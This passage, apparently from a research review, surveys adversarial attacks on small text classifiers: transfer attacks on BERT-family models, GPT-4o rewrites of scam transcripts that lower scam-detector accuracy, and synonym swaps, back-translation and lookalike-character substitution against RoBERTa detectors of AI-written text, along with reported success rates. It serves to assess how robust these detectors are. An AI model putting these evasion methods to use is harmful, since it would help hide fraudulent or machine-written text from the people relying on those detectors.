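Other recent attacks on small classifiers have succeeded. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% on IMDb against BERT, an LSTM and a CNN, using texts prepared on other models. The genetic search by Singh and colleagues sets no minimum for similarity to the original, so some of its successful substitutions may have changed the correct label. In *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025), GPT-4o's rewrites of phone scam transcripts lowered the accuracy of ten classifiers by an average of 16.2%.

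But not every small classifier depends on a few words. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attacked a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text, using word swaps proposed by BERT. The greedy search found no useful swap for 49 of 50 texts. Translating texts into other languages and back succeeded on 2%, and simplifying them succeeded on 6%. Replacing letters with lookalike characters succeeded on 41%, but a filter that converted the characters back reduced this to 2%.

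However, synonym swaps have defeated a similar detector. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* cites a 2024 test in which Zhou and colleagues used them to lower the AUC of a RoBERTa detector of machine-generated text from 0.996 to 0.511, close to random guessing. That one greedy search failed on 49 texts therefore doesn't prove that the first detector is robust.
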